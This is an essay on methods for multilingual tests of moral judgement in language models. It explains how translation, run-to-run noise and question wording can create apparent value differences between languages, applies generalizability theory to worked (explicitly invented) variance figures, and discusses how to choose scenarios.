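# Designing multilingual tests of moral judgement in language models: separating translation, run-to-run noise and wording from differences in values

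## What a multilingual moral benchmark measures and what can distort it

A multilingual moral benchmark is a set of short descriptions of conduct, called scenarios, that an evaluator puts to a language model in two or more languages to compare its verdicts. The evaluator adds a question to each scenario ("Was what she did wrong?"), reads a verdict from the reply, and turns the verdicts into a number, usually the share of replies that call the act wrong. The evaluator then repeats this with the scenarios in another language. A difference between the two numbers could mean that the model expresses different values in the two languages, but it could also come from translation, run-to-run noise or wording.

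*Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 datasets, defines moral judgement broadly as the evaluation of a behaviour or situation by some set of norms or principles, and the term has the same meaning here. The survey distinguishes the scenario from the label, which is somebody's judgement of the scenario and the standard for marking the model's answer. Labels are a weak point of the field. Most of the 45 datasets go back to three collections, which rest mainly on Reddit posts and crowdsourced answers. A comparison between languages can do without labels, because the evaluator can measure the model's Chinese replies against its English ones without deciding which verdict is correct. But the evaluator does need to know whether the two sets of replies answer the same question about the same act.

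### A ten-point gap with no difference in values

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator gives a model 100 scenarios in English and Chinese. The model calls the act wrong in 70% of its English replies and 60% of its Chinese replies. In one scenario, Anna's father is waiting for a medical test result when the doctor phones with bad news. Because it is his birthday, Anna deceives him about the call until the next day.

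The verdict may depend on how "deceives" is translated. Chinese has a close match in 欺骗 (*qīpiàn*), but a translator might choose 隐瞒 (*yǐnmán*), which is nearer to "keeps from". Anna would then lie to her father in the English version, but might only withhold something from him for a day in the Chinese one. A person or a model could condemn the first and excuse the second without any change in values. If the translator softened the decisive verb in ten of the hundred scenarios, and this changed the verdict each time, that alone would lower the score from 70% to 60%. Such errors may not cancel out, because a translation program that tends to choose the milder verb will do so in many scenarios.

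Even with a perfect translation, a model's answer can change from one run to the next, where a run is one reply to an identical prompt. A language model builds its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which makes replies largely repeatable. At higher temperatures the same prompt can produce "Yes, it was wrong" on one run and "No, it was not" on the next.

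Suppose the model calls Anna's act wrong 65% of the time in either language. With a single run in each, the two verdicts will disagree with probability 2 × 0.65 × 0.35, or about 46%. Much of this noise averages out over 100 scenarios. But if all of them were as finely balanced as Anna's, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more between the languages' rates of "wrong" verdicts, in either direction, in roughly one test in six. Real collections contain many acts that a model calls wrong every time, which makes chance gaps smaller. Setting the temperature to 0 mostly hides the noise. A model that gives "wrong" a 51% probability and the alternative 49% will then answer "wrong" on every run, and a trivial change to the prompt may be enough to change its answer.

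The wording of the question can distort the comparison in the same way. Suppose the English version is "Was Anna right to do this?" and the Chinese version is 安娜这样做错了吗, "Was Anna wrong to do this?" These questions differ in their keying, which is the choice of which of two opposite terms to name. Suppose also that the model has a slight tendency to answer "no" whatever the question, which turns 5 replies in 100 from "yes" to "no", and that without this tendency it would call the act wrong 65% of the time in both languages. Because "no" means that Anna was wrong in the English version but not in the Chinese one, the score rises to 70% in English and falls to 60% in Chinese. An evaluator who used both keyings in both languages, and averaged the share of replies that mean "the act was wrong", would get 65% in each.

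A gap in averages also doesn't show how many verdicts changed. A model could judge 70 of 100 scenarios "wrong" in English and 60 in Chinese because ten verdicts changed from "wrong" to "not wrong", or because 25 changed that way and 15 changed the other way. The flip rate, the share of scenarios on which the verdict differs, is 10% in the first case and 40% in the second. Equal scores can also mislead, since a softened translation can hide that a model is stricter in Chinese. Evaluators want to measure the language effect, the difference that remains after they account for translation, wording and run-to-run noise. Even this has explanations other than values, the most obvious being that the model understands one of the languages less well.

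### What the early studies had to leave open

The two studies described next tested models that laboratories have long since replaced, so their scores are not evidence about current systems. They still matter because neither could rule out rival explanations for its results.

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2023), Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues studied encoders, an older type of model that converts a sentence into a list of numbers and writes no reply. Because encoders give no verdict, they used a method called MoralDirection. It places approving and disapproving verbs in template questions such as "Should I [verb]?", finds the single axis along which the encoder's numbers for these questions differ most, and takes a sentence's position on that axis as its moral score, from about −1 (bad) to 1 (good). They compared a multilingual encoder with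 five monolingual ones in Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese. The multilingual model's scores correlated fairly closely with human ratings in each language (0.74 to 0.86). They then scored the items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a survey that psychologists have used in many countries. The models' scores differed by language, but not in a way that matched the average human answers from the corresponding countries.

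The scores did not depend on randomly drawn replies, so sampling could not distort them, but translation could. Hämmerl and colleagues used machine translation for the templates. When they turned to parallel film subtitles, the sentence pairs with the most extreme score gaps seemed at first to be mistranslated or misaligned. They filtered such pairs out and inspected 500 of the most discrepant remaining pairs for each comparison of models. Much of what they found was confusion over single words. The multilingual encoder gave "Pure poison" −0.69 and its German equivalent, "Pures Gift", 0.65, probably because the German word for poison looks like the English "gift". Correct translations could also shift scores. The questionnaire includes a deliberately neutral item, "Someone was good at math". The German version uses "gute Leistungen" (good performance or accomplishments), and both German-capable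 models scored it moderately positive. The models also handled negation poorly. Hämmerl and colleagues concluded that such problems ruled out any finer statement about culture, which seems right.

Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, moved on to chat models and to the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. The test presents a dilemma (should Heinz steal a drug to save his dying wife?) and 12 considerations. The respondent gives a verdict and ranks the four considerations that mattered most, which earn 40, 30, 20 and 10 points. Each consideration belongs to a stage in Kohlberg's theory, and the P-score counts the points that go to the two highest stages, where people reason from general principles. A respondent whose first and third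 choices come from those stages scores 40 + 20 = 60. Averaged over nine dilemmas, Khandelwal and colleagues obtained these P-scores:

| Language | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama2Chat-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.68 | 48.09 | 48.9 |
| Spanish | 54.12 | 51.18 | 40.72 |
| Russian | 53.27 | 42.27 | 40.62 |
| Chinese | 49.44 | 45.26 | 36.24 |
| Swahili | 47.43 | 39.12 | 30.25 |
| Hindi | 42.39 | 25.63 | not tested |

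The models scored lowest in Hindi and Swahili, and the obvious possible explanation is poor command of the language. ChatGPT's Hindi score was no better than choosing considerations at random would give, and Llama2Chat answered Swahili and even some Chinese prompts in English. Translation could also have distorted the results. Google Translate produced the single version of each dilemma in each language and translated the replies back into English before the answers were extracted, so an error in translating a reply would count as a feature of the model's moral reasoning. Native speakers checked the dilemmas and suggested changes to only a word or two in each, which is good evidence against gross errors but weaker evidence against subtle ones, such as a verb that is slightly too mild. The models generated all replies at temperature 0, and the 48 arrangements of options and considerations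 for each dilemma varied their order but not their wording.

Nine dilemmas is also a very small sample. GPT-4's Chinese score is 6.2 points below its English score, but two dilemmas, Heinz and one about students who occupy a building to protest against the Vietnam War, account for almost nine-tenths of that gap. Over the other seven, the gap is less than one point. GPT-4 may have expressed different views on theft and protest in Chinese, but flaws in the translations of those two dilemmas could have produced the same result.

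Khandelwal and colleagues also compared the verdicts themselves. For GPT-4 and Llama2Chat, the Russian verdicts disagreed most with those in the other languages. They suggested that this might reflect Russia's distance from English-speaking countries on the World Values Survey's cultural map. But the map places China close to Russia, and the Chinese and Russian verdicts differed for all three models. They offered a further hypothesis to explain this difference, but said they could only speculate about causes.

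*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's reasoning model, scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese on the same test. That six-point gap is about the same as GPT-4's. The resemblance might come from a moral outlook common to Chinese-language training data, or from anything in the test that works differently in Chinese.

Other recent work has added languages without removing the ambiguity. *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) found that, on one set of moral questions with labelled answers, five models scored between 86% and 96% in English and between 54% and 87% in Vietnamese. However, a model that misreads a Vietnamese sentence loses marks just as a model with different values would. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested six languages and found that verdicts changed with the language while the reasoning behind them stayed more alike. *Do Large Language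 Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) included a better check. It used nine languages and two groups of scenarios: 15 where the verdict might reasonably depend on a country's institutions, and 9 controls where it should not. The languages diverged no more on the first group than on the controls. Much of the divergence may therefore have little to do with the societies that speak the languages.

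Translation practice has changed less than one might expect. *Geometry of Values* (2026) still uses one Google translation of each dilemma and checks a small sample, though it claims only to test robustness to a change of language and expressly disclaims cross-cultural equivalence. *MET* (2026) objects that directly translated benchmarks fail to adapt culture-specific items. The objection is fair, but adaptation can also change what is being judged. If a translator replaces a church wedding with a local ceremony, the two versions no longer describe quite the same act, and a changed verdict may be a response to the changed facts.

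### Two studies of the distortions themselves

Two studies from 2026 address the measurement problem directly. The larger, *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026), collected 1,104,574 replies from eight models in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. Its set of prompts, FAR-6, contains up to 105 scenarios per language (45 in Korean and French). Of the 105, 85 come from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a published set with human ratings of wrongness, and 20 are new. The study tests when different ways of asking a question and reading the answer recover the same judgement, and when they pick up only a habit of answering, such as the preference for "no" in Anna's case. It found that preference in every combination of model and language under plain questions.

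Huang and colleagues asked about the same scenario in several forms, including "Was what Finn did wrong?", "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" and a version that offers both "wrong" and "right". They used both keyings throughout and asked for replies ranging from a free sentence to a single letter. They classified each reply by applying a fixed rule to its opening word or letter, and for many replies they also had another language model classify the whole sentence. Because both methods are applied to the same reply, any disagreement must come from the classification. They also generated three replies to each prompt in a subset, which gives some measure of run-to-run noise.

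*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) examines whether a model's moral verdict changes with the language in which it receives a story or the language in which it writes out its reasoning. In the opening example, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she first takes a paternity test. A model condemns the parents when it gets the story in English and sides with them when it gets the story in Chinese. The usual test changes both the input language and the reasoning language at once, so it can't show which of them changed the verdict.

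Li and colleagues therefore varied the language of the story and the language of reasoning independently, so that a model might receive an English story with an instruction to reason in Chinese, or the reverse. They tested 13 models, nine of them in all four combinations, on 847 dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and 1,048 adapted from CMoralEval, a Chinese benchmark. Language models translated each set into the other language. The researchers ran every prompt once, at temperature 0, so their main comparison does not directly measure how often a verdict would change on a second run.

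## Stating the claim and laying out the design

An evaluator has to settle on a claim before choosing a design, because the same replies can support one claim about languages and leave another open. Huang and colleagues tested eight models in six languages and compiled each model's scores on every scenario in each language into a profile. They then found the closest match for each of the 48 profiles. When they measured similarity by correlation, the closest match was the same model in another language for 25 profiles. The count was 30 when they used the average difference between scores, and 39 when they used correlation after subtracting what the models had in common in each language. Random matching would give about five. All three counts come from the same replies, so how strongly they support the claim that "models keep their moral character across languages" depends on what the evaluator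 means by character.

### Three claims and what each of them needs

The claim "the model is harsher in English" compares the average judgement scores in English and Chinese. The judgement score is the share of replies that assert a fixed proposition ("the act was wrong"), averaged over both keyings. Errors in the scores for individual scenarios tend to average out over a hundred scenarios, but a translator's general preference for mild verbs lowers the Chinese average. The evaluator therefore needs several translators but can manage with few replies per scenario.

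The claim "the model ranks wrongs differently" is about order. A model might treat deceiving a father as worse than keeping a lost wallet in English and the reverse in Chinese, even though its average scores in the two languages agree. A translator who makes every act sound slightly milder barely affects this comparison, because the order stays the same. But the evaluator now needs an accurate score for every scenario, which takes several translations of each and many more replies.

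A small, noisy test will often miss a real difference between languages, so failing to find one does not establish that a model is consistent across them. The evaluator must set an equivalence margin in advance, the largest difference that will still count as no difference in practice. The evaluator must also say what is supposed to be the same, because averages can agree while many verdicts flip. A high correlation can hide changes too. Huang and colleagues found that one model's scores in two languages correlated at 0.88 on average but still differed by 0.10 per scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1. A claim of consistency also needs a baseline from within a single language. If 12% of verdicts flip between English and Chinese, it matters whether 2% or 11% flip between two Chinese translations of the same scenarios.

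### The score as a sum

The method for planning such a test is generalizability theory, which comes from educational measurement and separates the sources of error in a score. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) introduces it with a writing test in which several raters mark everyone's answers to several essay questions. A mark depends on the writer's ability, but also on the questions and the raters. Conditions of measurement such as these last two are called facets. The part of the variation in scores that comes from each source is its variance component. An investigator estimates these components in a first study, then uses them to predict the error of designs not yet run. In Brennan's invented figures, the questions vary more than the raters, so adding questions reduces error faster than adding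 raters.

The same bookkeeping works for the running example, the test with a ten-point gap between English and Chinese. The evaluator has at least one rendering of each of the 100 scenarios in each language, a rendering being one particular translation of one scenario. A translation pipeline is the translator, program or procedure that produces a whole set of renderings. The evaluator also asks about each scenario in one or more wording variants, which are rewrites meant to leave every morally relevant fact unchanged. A reply scores 1 if it means that the act was wrong and 0 if it means that it was not. For one model, the score of a single reply is then a sum:

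score = average + language + scenario + scenario-by-language + pipeline + pipeline-by-scenario + wording + wording-by-language + run

The sum has no keying term because the evaluator uses both keyings equally often with every wording. The table explains the terms and gives invented variances for the calculations that follow.

| Term | What it covers | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The model is generally harsher in one language | the quantity sought |
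| Scenario | Some acts look worse than others in any language | 0.11 |
| Scenario-by-language | The model is harsher on Anna's deception in English than its general harshness there would predict | 0.0225 |
| Pipeline | A translator prefers mild verbs throughout | 0.0009 |
| Pipeline-by-scenario | A translator softens the verb in Anna's scenario only | 0.01 |
| Wording | One phrasing draws more "wrong" verdicts in both languages | cancels |
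| Wording-by-language | One phrasing draws more "wrong" verdicts in English only | 0.0004 |
| Run | Chance variation between replies to an identical prompt | 0.08 |

Square roots make the variances easier to read. A pipeline variance of 0.0009 means that translators typically shift the average by 3 percentage points, and 0.0225 means that the model's view of a particular act typically shifts by 15 points in a given language. (Adding effects together is an approximation for yes-or-no verdicts. If a model condemns an act every time, a harsher translation can't raise its score.)

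To compare the languages, the evaluator subtracts the Chinese score from the English one. Suppose the model calls Anna's act "wrong" 20 points more often than the average act, whatever the language. That adds 20 points to both scores, so the difference doesn't change. The same goes for a wording that makes the model stricter in both languages. These two main effects cancel, leaving only run noise and the terms that involve a language or a translation. Brennan makes a parallel distinction in the writing test, where an essay question that is hard for everybody distorts each writer's absolute mark but doesn't affect comparisons between writers.

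Scenario and wording effects cancel only if both languages use the same scenarios and wordings. If an evaluator collected 100 scenarios from English speakers and a different 100 from Chinese speakers, the scenario variance of 0.11 would again add to the error in the comparison. Wordings can cause the same problem, though less obviously. Huang and colleagues wrote their question templates separately in each language, which makes the questions more natural. But if the third Chinese wording has no English counterpart, its general strictness doesn't cancel, and the wording variance also adds to the error.

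### Why one translation per language is never enough

Two factors are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other. Scenarios and languages are crossed here because each scenario appears in both languages. One factor is nested in another if each of its levels occurs within only one level of the other. Translations are nested in languages because a Chinese translation exists only in Chinese. This is true even if the same program translates into several languages, since it may soften verbs in Chinese but not in German. In each language, the evaluator sees only the combined effect of the language and the translation.

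With one pipeline per language, the language and pipeline terms enter every score only as a sum. Suppose Chinese scores stay ten points lower however often the evaluator repeats the test. The model could be ten points less harsh in Chinese, with equally faithful translations. It could also be equally harsh in both languages, with a milder Chinese translation that lowers scores by ten points, or five points harsher in Chinese, with a translation that lowers scores by fifteen. All three explanations predict the same replies to every prompt with the same probabilities, so no statistical method or number of further runs can distinguish them. The scenario-by-language and pipeline-by-scenario terms are inseparable for the same reason, so the design can't support claims about language differences in either average scores or the ranking of scenarios.

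Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". His example is an essay test with two types of task, narrative and persuasive, and one question of each type. If a group does badly on the persuasive question, the cause may be persuasive writing or that particular question. Repeating or enlarging the study doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The estimated reliability can also depend heavily on how the analyst treats the merged effect. In Brennan's invented figures, the reliability coefficient, the share of variation in the marks that reflects real differences between writers, should be 0.78. With only one question per type, an analyst gets 0.68 by treating question and type together as a random draw and 0.92 by treating them together as fixed.

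His remedy is a supplementary study with at least two questions per type, which can be smaller than the main one. For a multilingual benchmark, that would mean commissioning a second and third translation of perhaps 30 of the 100 scenarios. This would be an inexpensive way to repair an existing dataset, though 30 scenarios give only a rough idea of how much pipelines differ.

Studies of moral judgement have mostly relied on indirect evidence to argue that translation does not fully explain their results. Li and colleagues report that their Chinese dilemmas scored higher than their Reddit ones on a computed measure of how well translation preserved meaning (0.79 against 0.71), yet showed larger effects. They also note that some models shifted with the language while others stayed balanced, which a uniform translation effect could not explain. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that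 translation explains everything, but average similarity can stay high when one decisive verb is mistranslated. A softened verb might also change the answer of a model that was nearly evenly split without changing that of a model with a stronger leaning. *One Model, Many Morals* concludes that translation alone cannot explain its differences, partly because models still did best in English on a dataset whose labels came from speakers of each language. This answers the objection that the labels favoured English because they came from English speakers, but it does not show how much a second translation of the other datasets would have changed the scores.

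When a task has a checkable outcome, researchers can trace failures to their source. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI agents that carry out tasks with simulated apps such as email and calendars. It attributed 55% of the gap between English and ten other languages to the agents, 35% to translation defects and 10% to the automatic marking. A moral verdict has no correct outcome to check against, so an evaluator has to vary the translations to estimate how much of a gap comes from translation. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) used independent German translations to compare how well language models predict the same content in English and German, and its preferred measure placed English ahead of all four German versions. A similarly well-supported finding about moral judgement would be that a model was harsher in English than in each of four Chinese translations.

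### What more translations cannot remove

Using several pipelines shows how much translators differ, but not what they have in common. If every available program learned from similar texts and translates "deceives" as the milder 隐瞒 ("keeps from"), the average over ten programs will be just as mild as the average over two. This shared mildness is a constant for Chinese in the sum, so it can't be distinguished from the language term.

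Some of the differences from the English that translations share come from the choice of pipelines. The evaluator can reduce these by choosing dissimilar pipelines, such as a human translator and two programs from different developers. The rest come from the language. If no Chinese verb has quite the force of "deceives", every competent translation will differ from the English in the same direction, and the test will measure the model's response to the act as Chinese can express it. Adding translations can't settle whether a difference in that response counts as a difference in values, because that is a question of interpretation.

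If the scenarios were first written in English, only the Chinese text is a translation, so any effect that translated prose has on a model will look like an effect of Chinese. Researchers can avoid this by writing the scenarios in a third language and translating them into both, or by including scenarios that originated in each language, as Li and colleagues did. In the second design, an effect of translation would widen the gap between the languages in one set of scenarios and narrow it in the other, whereas a real language difference would have the same direction in both.

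### Spending the same 3,000 calls differently

The components lead directly to the error of the comparison. Brennan's rule is to divide each one by the number of separate draws that the design averages over. With S scenarios, T pipelines per language, W wordings and R runs per wording, the variance of the difference between two languages is

2 × [σ²(pipeline)/T + σ²(scenario-by-language)/S + σ²(pipeline-by-scenario)/(ST) + σ²(wording-by-language)/W + σ²(run)/(STWR)]

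where σ² stands for a variance component and the 2 is there because each language contributes its own errors. The standard error, the typical size of the error in the measured gap, is the square root of the whole expression. Only the last term contains R. Runs therefore reduce run noise and nothing else.

Suppose the budget allows 3,000 calls per language for 100 scenarios. With one translation, one wording and 30 runs, the bracket is 0.0009 + 0.000225 + 0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0.000027, or about 0.00165. Doubling it and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. More than half of the variance comes from the pipelines, and less than 2% from the runs. Three translations, five wordings and two runs use the same number of calls and reduce the standard error to 3.6 points.

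| Pipelines (T) | Wordings (W) | Runs (R) | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.4 |

If the variance components are known, the 95% interval for the ten-point gap is about −1 to 21 points under the first design and 3 to 17 with three translations and five wordings. Only the second interval excludes zero. In practice, an evaluator using the first design could not calculate its standard error of 5.7 points, because the pipeline variance can't be estimated from a single pipeline.

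Treating the 3,000 replies in each language as independent observations is a common shortcut that understates the uncertainty in a claim about the languages. The usual formula for percentages then gives a standard error of 1.2 points and an interval of about 8 to 12. Counting only the run noise in the table gives a standard error of 0.7 points, which is correct for the narrow claim that these particular English texts draw more "wrong" verdicts than these Chinese ones, but far too small for a claim about the languages. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied generalizability theory to language-model ratings of safety and ideology and found a comparable error, with conventional standard errors 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. In his simulations, adding items made the problem worse, because the intervals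 shrank while the error from prompts and judges stayed the same.

It also matters whether the scenarios count as a sample. If the claim concerns only these 100, the scenario-by-language term is part of the result, not error, and the 3.6 falls to 3.0. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. They found that intervals from pooled runs were about half as wide as they should be for new problems and twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model. They used a low temperature of 0.3, and repetition would help more where replies vary more.

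Evidence from closer to moral judgement points the same way. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked models about outcomes such as shutdown in five question formats, with five repetitions each. The reliability of a model's ordering of the outcomes was 0.35. He projects that ten repetitions would raise it to 0.38 and ten formats to 0.52. His balanced analysis covers only five models, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the difference between the two projections is large. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) directly compared rewording a question with repeating it, using factual and mathematical questions and older models. When models made five attempts at each question, using five wordings instead of one increased the number of questions they answered correctly at least once and reduced the number they answered correctly all five times.

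Wording does not always matter this much. In Messing's safety data, it accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of model to judge the replies accounted for 44%. At the other extreme, *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had GPT-5.1 sort statements of values and found that its average orderings under different paraphrases correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. An evaluator can't know beforehand how much wording will matter, so a small pilot is worth running.

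Translation is the main expense if people make or check the renderings. Three pipelines require 300 renderings per language, compared with 100 for one pipeline. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of repetitions from the relative cost of a new problem and a new run, and the same reasoning works for renderings. In the running example, the best number of calls per rendering is the square root of 0.8 × (cost of a rendering ÷ cost of a call). The 0.8 is the run variance per scenario average (0.08/100) divided by the variance that a new pipeline reduces (0.0009 + 0.01/100). The design with three pipelines and five wordings makes ten calls per rendering, which is about right when a rendering costs 125 times as much as a call. If a professional translation costs 3,000 times as much, nearly 50 calls per rendering are worthwhile. An unchecked machine rendering may cost no more than a call,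 and then almost all the budget should go to new renderings rather than repeat calls. At any price, the design needs at least two pipelines, because a single pipeline can't separate the effect of translation from a difference in values.

An evaluator limited to 300 renderings per language must also choose between more scenarios and more translations of each. With five wordings and two runs, 300 scenarios translated once give a standard error of 4.7 points. The error falls to 3.8 with 150 scenarios translated twice, and to 3.6 with either 100 translated three times or 75 translated four times. It begins to rise again with 60 scenarios translated five times.

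The other two claims need different calculations. For a ranking, run noise is divided by the number of replies per scenario, 30 in these designs, rather than by all 3,000. Suppose the model ranks the acts identically in both languages. With one translation and one reply in each, noise would still reduce the correlation between scenario scores to about 0.55. With three translations, five wordings and two runs, the correlation would be 0.95, so an observed correlation of 0.8 would be a sign of real disagreement. For a claim of consistency, even the three-translation design may be too weak. Its 90% interval, which evaluators commonly compare with an equivalence margin, extends six points either side of the measured gap. If the margin is five points, the evaluator could not establish consistency even with a measured gap of zero. Six translations of 200 scenarios, with five wordings and two runs,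 would narrow the interval to about 4.4 points either side, but would require 1,200 renderings and 12,000 calls per language.

### What to fix before collecting data

The evaluator first states the claim, the measure that will test it, the equivalence margin if there is one, and the range of scenarios and translations to which the result should apply. An evaluator who leaves these open can pick whichever defensible analysis gives the most interesting answer. Messing cites a re-examination of studies that used language models to label data, in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

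A pilot then gives rough estimates of the variance components needed to choose S, T, W and R. It should cross several pipelines with several wordings on the same scenarios and repeat some prompts word for word. Without repeats, run noise can't be distinguished from effects the formula omits. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crossed five factors with one observation per combination, so its highest-order interaction can't be separated from residual error. In a moral test, the omitted effect might be a wording that changes the verdict on one scenario in one language. If the pilot shows such an effect, the formula needs another term, divided by S × W when the same wordings are used with every translation.

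Variance components estimated from a small pilot are very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which applied generalizability theory to five models under four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software around a model), estimated a reliability of 0.25 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. A sensible check is to repeat the calculation with a less favourable value. If the pipeline variance were twice the assumed 0.0009, the standard error would rise from 3.6 points to 4.4.

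The plan should also include rules for unusable data. These should set out which faults disqualify a rendering, decided before anyone sees the verdicts, and how to handle refusals and replies that take no side. Such replies may be more common in one language, and dropping them can then create an apparent difference between languages or hide a real one. Hung's method required a score for every combination of model, format, outcome and repetition, but 158 of 3,000 were missing. All the missing scores came from three models, so he had to exclude those models and limit his conclusions to the rest. He had committed the exclusion rule to the project's repository before the main run, though he notes that this is weaker than registering it publicly with a third party.

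He also ran his analysis on 200 simulated datasets in which the question format had no effect. On average, the analysis still attributed 28% of the differences between models to the format, which gave him a baseline for his actual figure of 88%. An evaluator of moral judgement can likewise simulate replies with no underlying difference between the two languages and measure how large a gap the planned design still produces.

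## Choosing the scenarios and varying their wording

The standard-error formula treats the 100 scenarios as interchangeable, but real scenarios are not. A translator has fewer chances to make a mistake in a two-line vignette than in a long confession from a web forum. For a famous dilemma, the model may reproduce an answer from its training data. If every act in the set is plainly monstrous, the model will condemn all of them in both languages, and the test will miss differences that might appear with other scenarios.

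### Where scenarios come from

Psychologists have already written and rated many suitable vignettes, including the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. Each vignette briefly describes someone's conduct and comes with an average rating of how wrong people found it, so an evaluator can choose acts ranging from harmless to terrible without using a model to rate them. But the ratings are for the English texts, and an act that English readers agreed about may divide Chinese readers. The set has also been public for over a decade, so current models have probably been trained on it. Huang and colleagues took 85 vignettes from the set, including 16 in which someone breaks a social convention but no moral rule. These help identify a model that condemns anything unusual.

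Templates give more control. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from more than 200 countries chose whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The paper's dataset, MultiTP, presents this choice as text, with one fixed sentence describing the brake failure and two slots for the possible victims, such as a boy and an elderly man. Filling the slots gave 460 English vignettes that vary species, gender, age, fitness, social status or the number of lives. Google Translate turned these into 107 languages, and presenting each pair of victims in both orders brought the total to 98,440 prompts. Jin and colleagues ran 19 models at temperature 0 and recorded how often each one spared the young, women, humans and so on in each language.

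If two victims differ only in age, age must explain a consistent preference between them. A translator who softens "die" softens it for both victims, so translation error is less likely to distort this preference than a rate of "wrong" verdicts. But the vignettes share sentences, and the entire English set uses only 61 different words, so a mistake in the Georgian version of the opening line would recur in every Georgian vignette. In the running example, the formula divides scenario-specific translation error by the number of scenarios. If the scenarios came from a template and all of that error were in the shared text, it would no longer average out, and the standard error of the design with three pipelines and five wordings would rise from 3.6 points to 8.9. One of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, gave animals' lives more weight in a group of languages that includes Georgian and Filipino than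 in the other languages, where it always saved the humans. With one translation per language, nobody can tell whether this difference comes from the model's preferences or from the wording of the translations.

Forum posts, by contrast, describe real quarrels, with complications that no researcher would think to invent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum that Li and colleagues also used. Such posts are long, and the narrator is one of the parties and assumes a good deal of local knowledge. Clausen and colleagues point out that Reddit's contributors are mostly young men in North America. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used only posts from January to March 2025, to reduce the chance that the posts were in their four models' training data. But the training data of a model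 trained in 2026 may well include those posts and the commenters' verdicts, so an evaluator who relies on recency has to collect new posts for each generation of models.

The remaining option is to use scenarios that people wrote in each language. CMoralEval, the Chinese benchmark that Li and colleagues adapted, draws on television programmes about moral conflicts, newspaper columns and academic papers. Its material is originally Chinese but not necessarily neutral. According to Clausen and colleagues, its creators defined morality by a combination of Confucianism and the Communist Party's concept of civic morality. It is less clear whether the scenarios in UniMoral, a multilingual set, are native. *One Model, Many Morals* describes its scenarios and human judgements as natively and independently collected in each language. Clausen and colleagues say that the scenarios come from Reddit and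 from language models, and they doubt that these represent much cultural diversity. The two accounts may still be compatible on the judgements, which came from speakers of each language and which matter later as evidence about values. An evaluator who wants native scenarios should check who wrote them.

Native sets avoid translation effects, but differences between scenarios no longer cancel when the languages are compared. In the running example, 100 English scenarios and 100 different Chinese ones would give a standard error of 5.4 points, compared with 3.6 for three translations of a shared set. Adding scenarios would reduce the 5.4-point error, but it would not correct the bias if the Chinese writers had chosen milder misdeeds. Li and colleagues translated each native set into the other language, which lets scenario differences cancel again but reintroduces translation effects.

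Clausen and colleagues also traced which datasets borrow from which, and this is worth checking before combining two of them. Several later benchmarks with other names include material from ETHICS, an English collection written partly by crowdworkers in North America and Britain. Agreement between a model's results on two of these benchmarks adds little evidence, because the model may be answering the same questions twice.

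### Culture-bound details and famous dilemmas

Suppose a scenario says that a man leaves a restaurant without tipping. Readers in the United States will assume that the waiter depends on tips, but readers in China, where few customers tip, will not. A model that condemns the man in English and excuses him in Chinese could be applying the same principle, that workers should get the pay they count on, to different assumed facts. The evaluator can usually fix such a scenario by stating the missing fact ("the staff earn most of their income from tips") or by naming the country in both versions. If neither works, it is better to drop the scenario.

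Some benchmarks ask about one country's moral standards, whatever the language of the test. Clausen and colleagues note that the professionally translated version of MMLU, a general test of knowledge, covers only those of the United States in 2020. If a model answers differently in Swahili, that shows only that it is less accurate about American opinion in Swahili.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* screened its vignettes on seven criteria fixed in advance, including cultural authenticity and structural fidelity to the English version. These two criteria conflict when details are adapted to each culture. A vignette about bribing a building inspector may need a different official, sum and risk of punishment to sound authentic elsewhere, and each change makes it less faithful. For a comparison between languages, I would put fidelity first, because both versions then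 describe the same act, even if it sounds slightly foreign in both.

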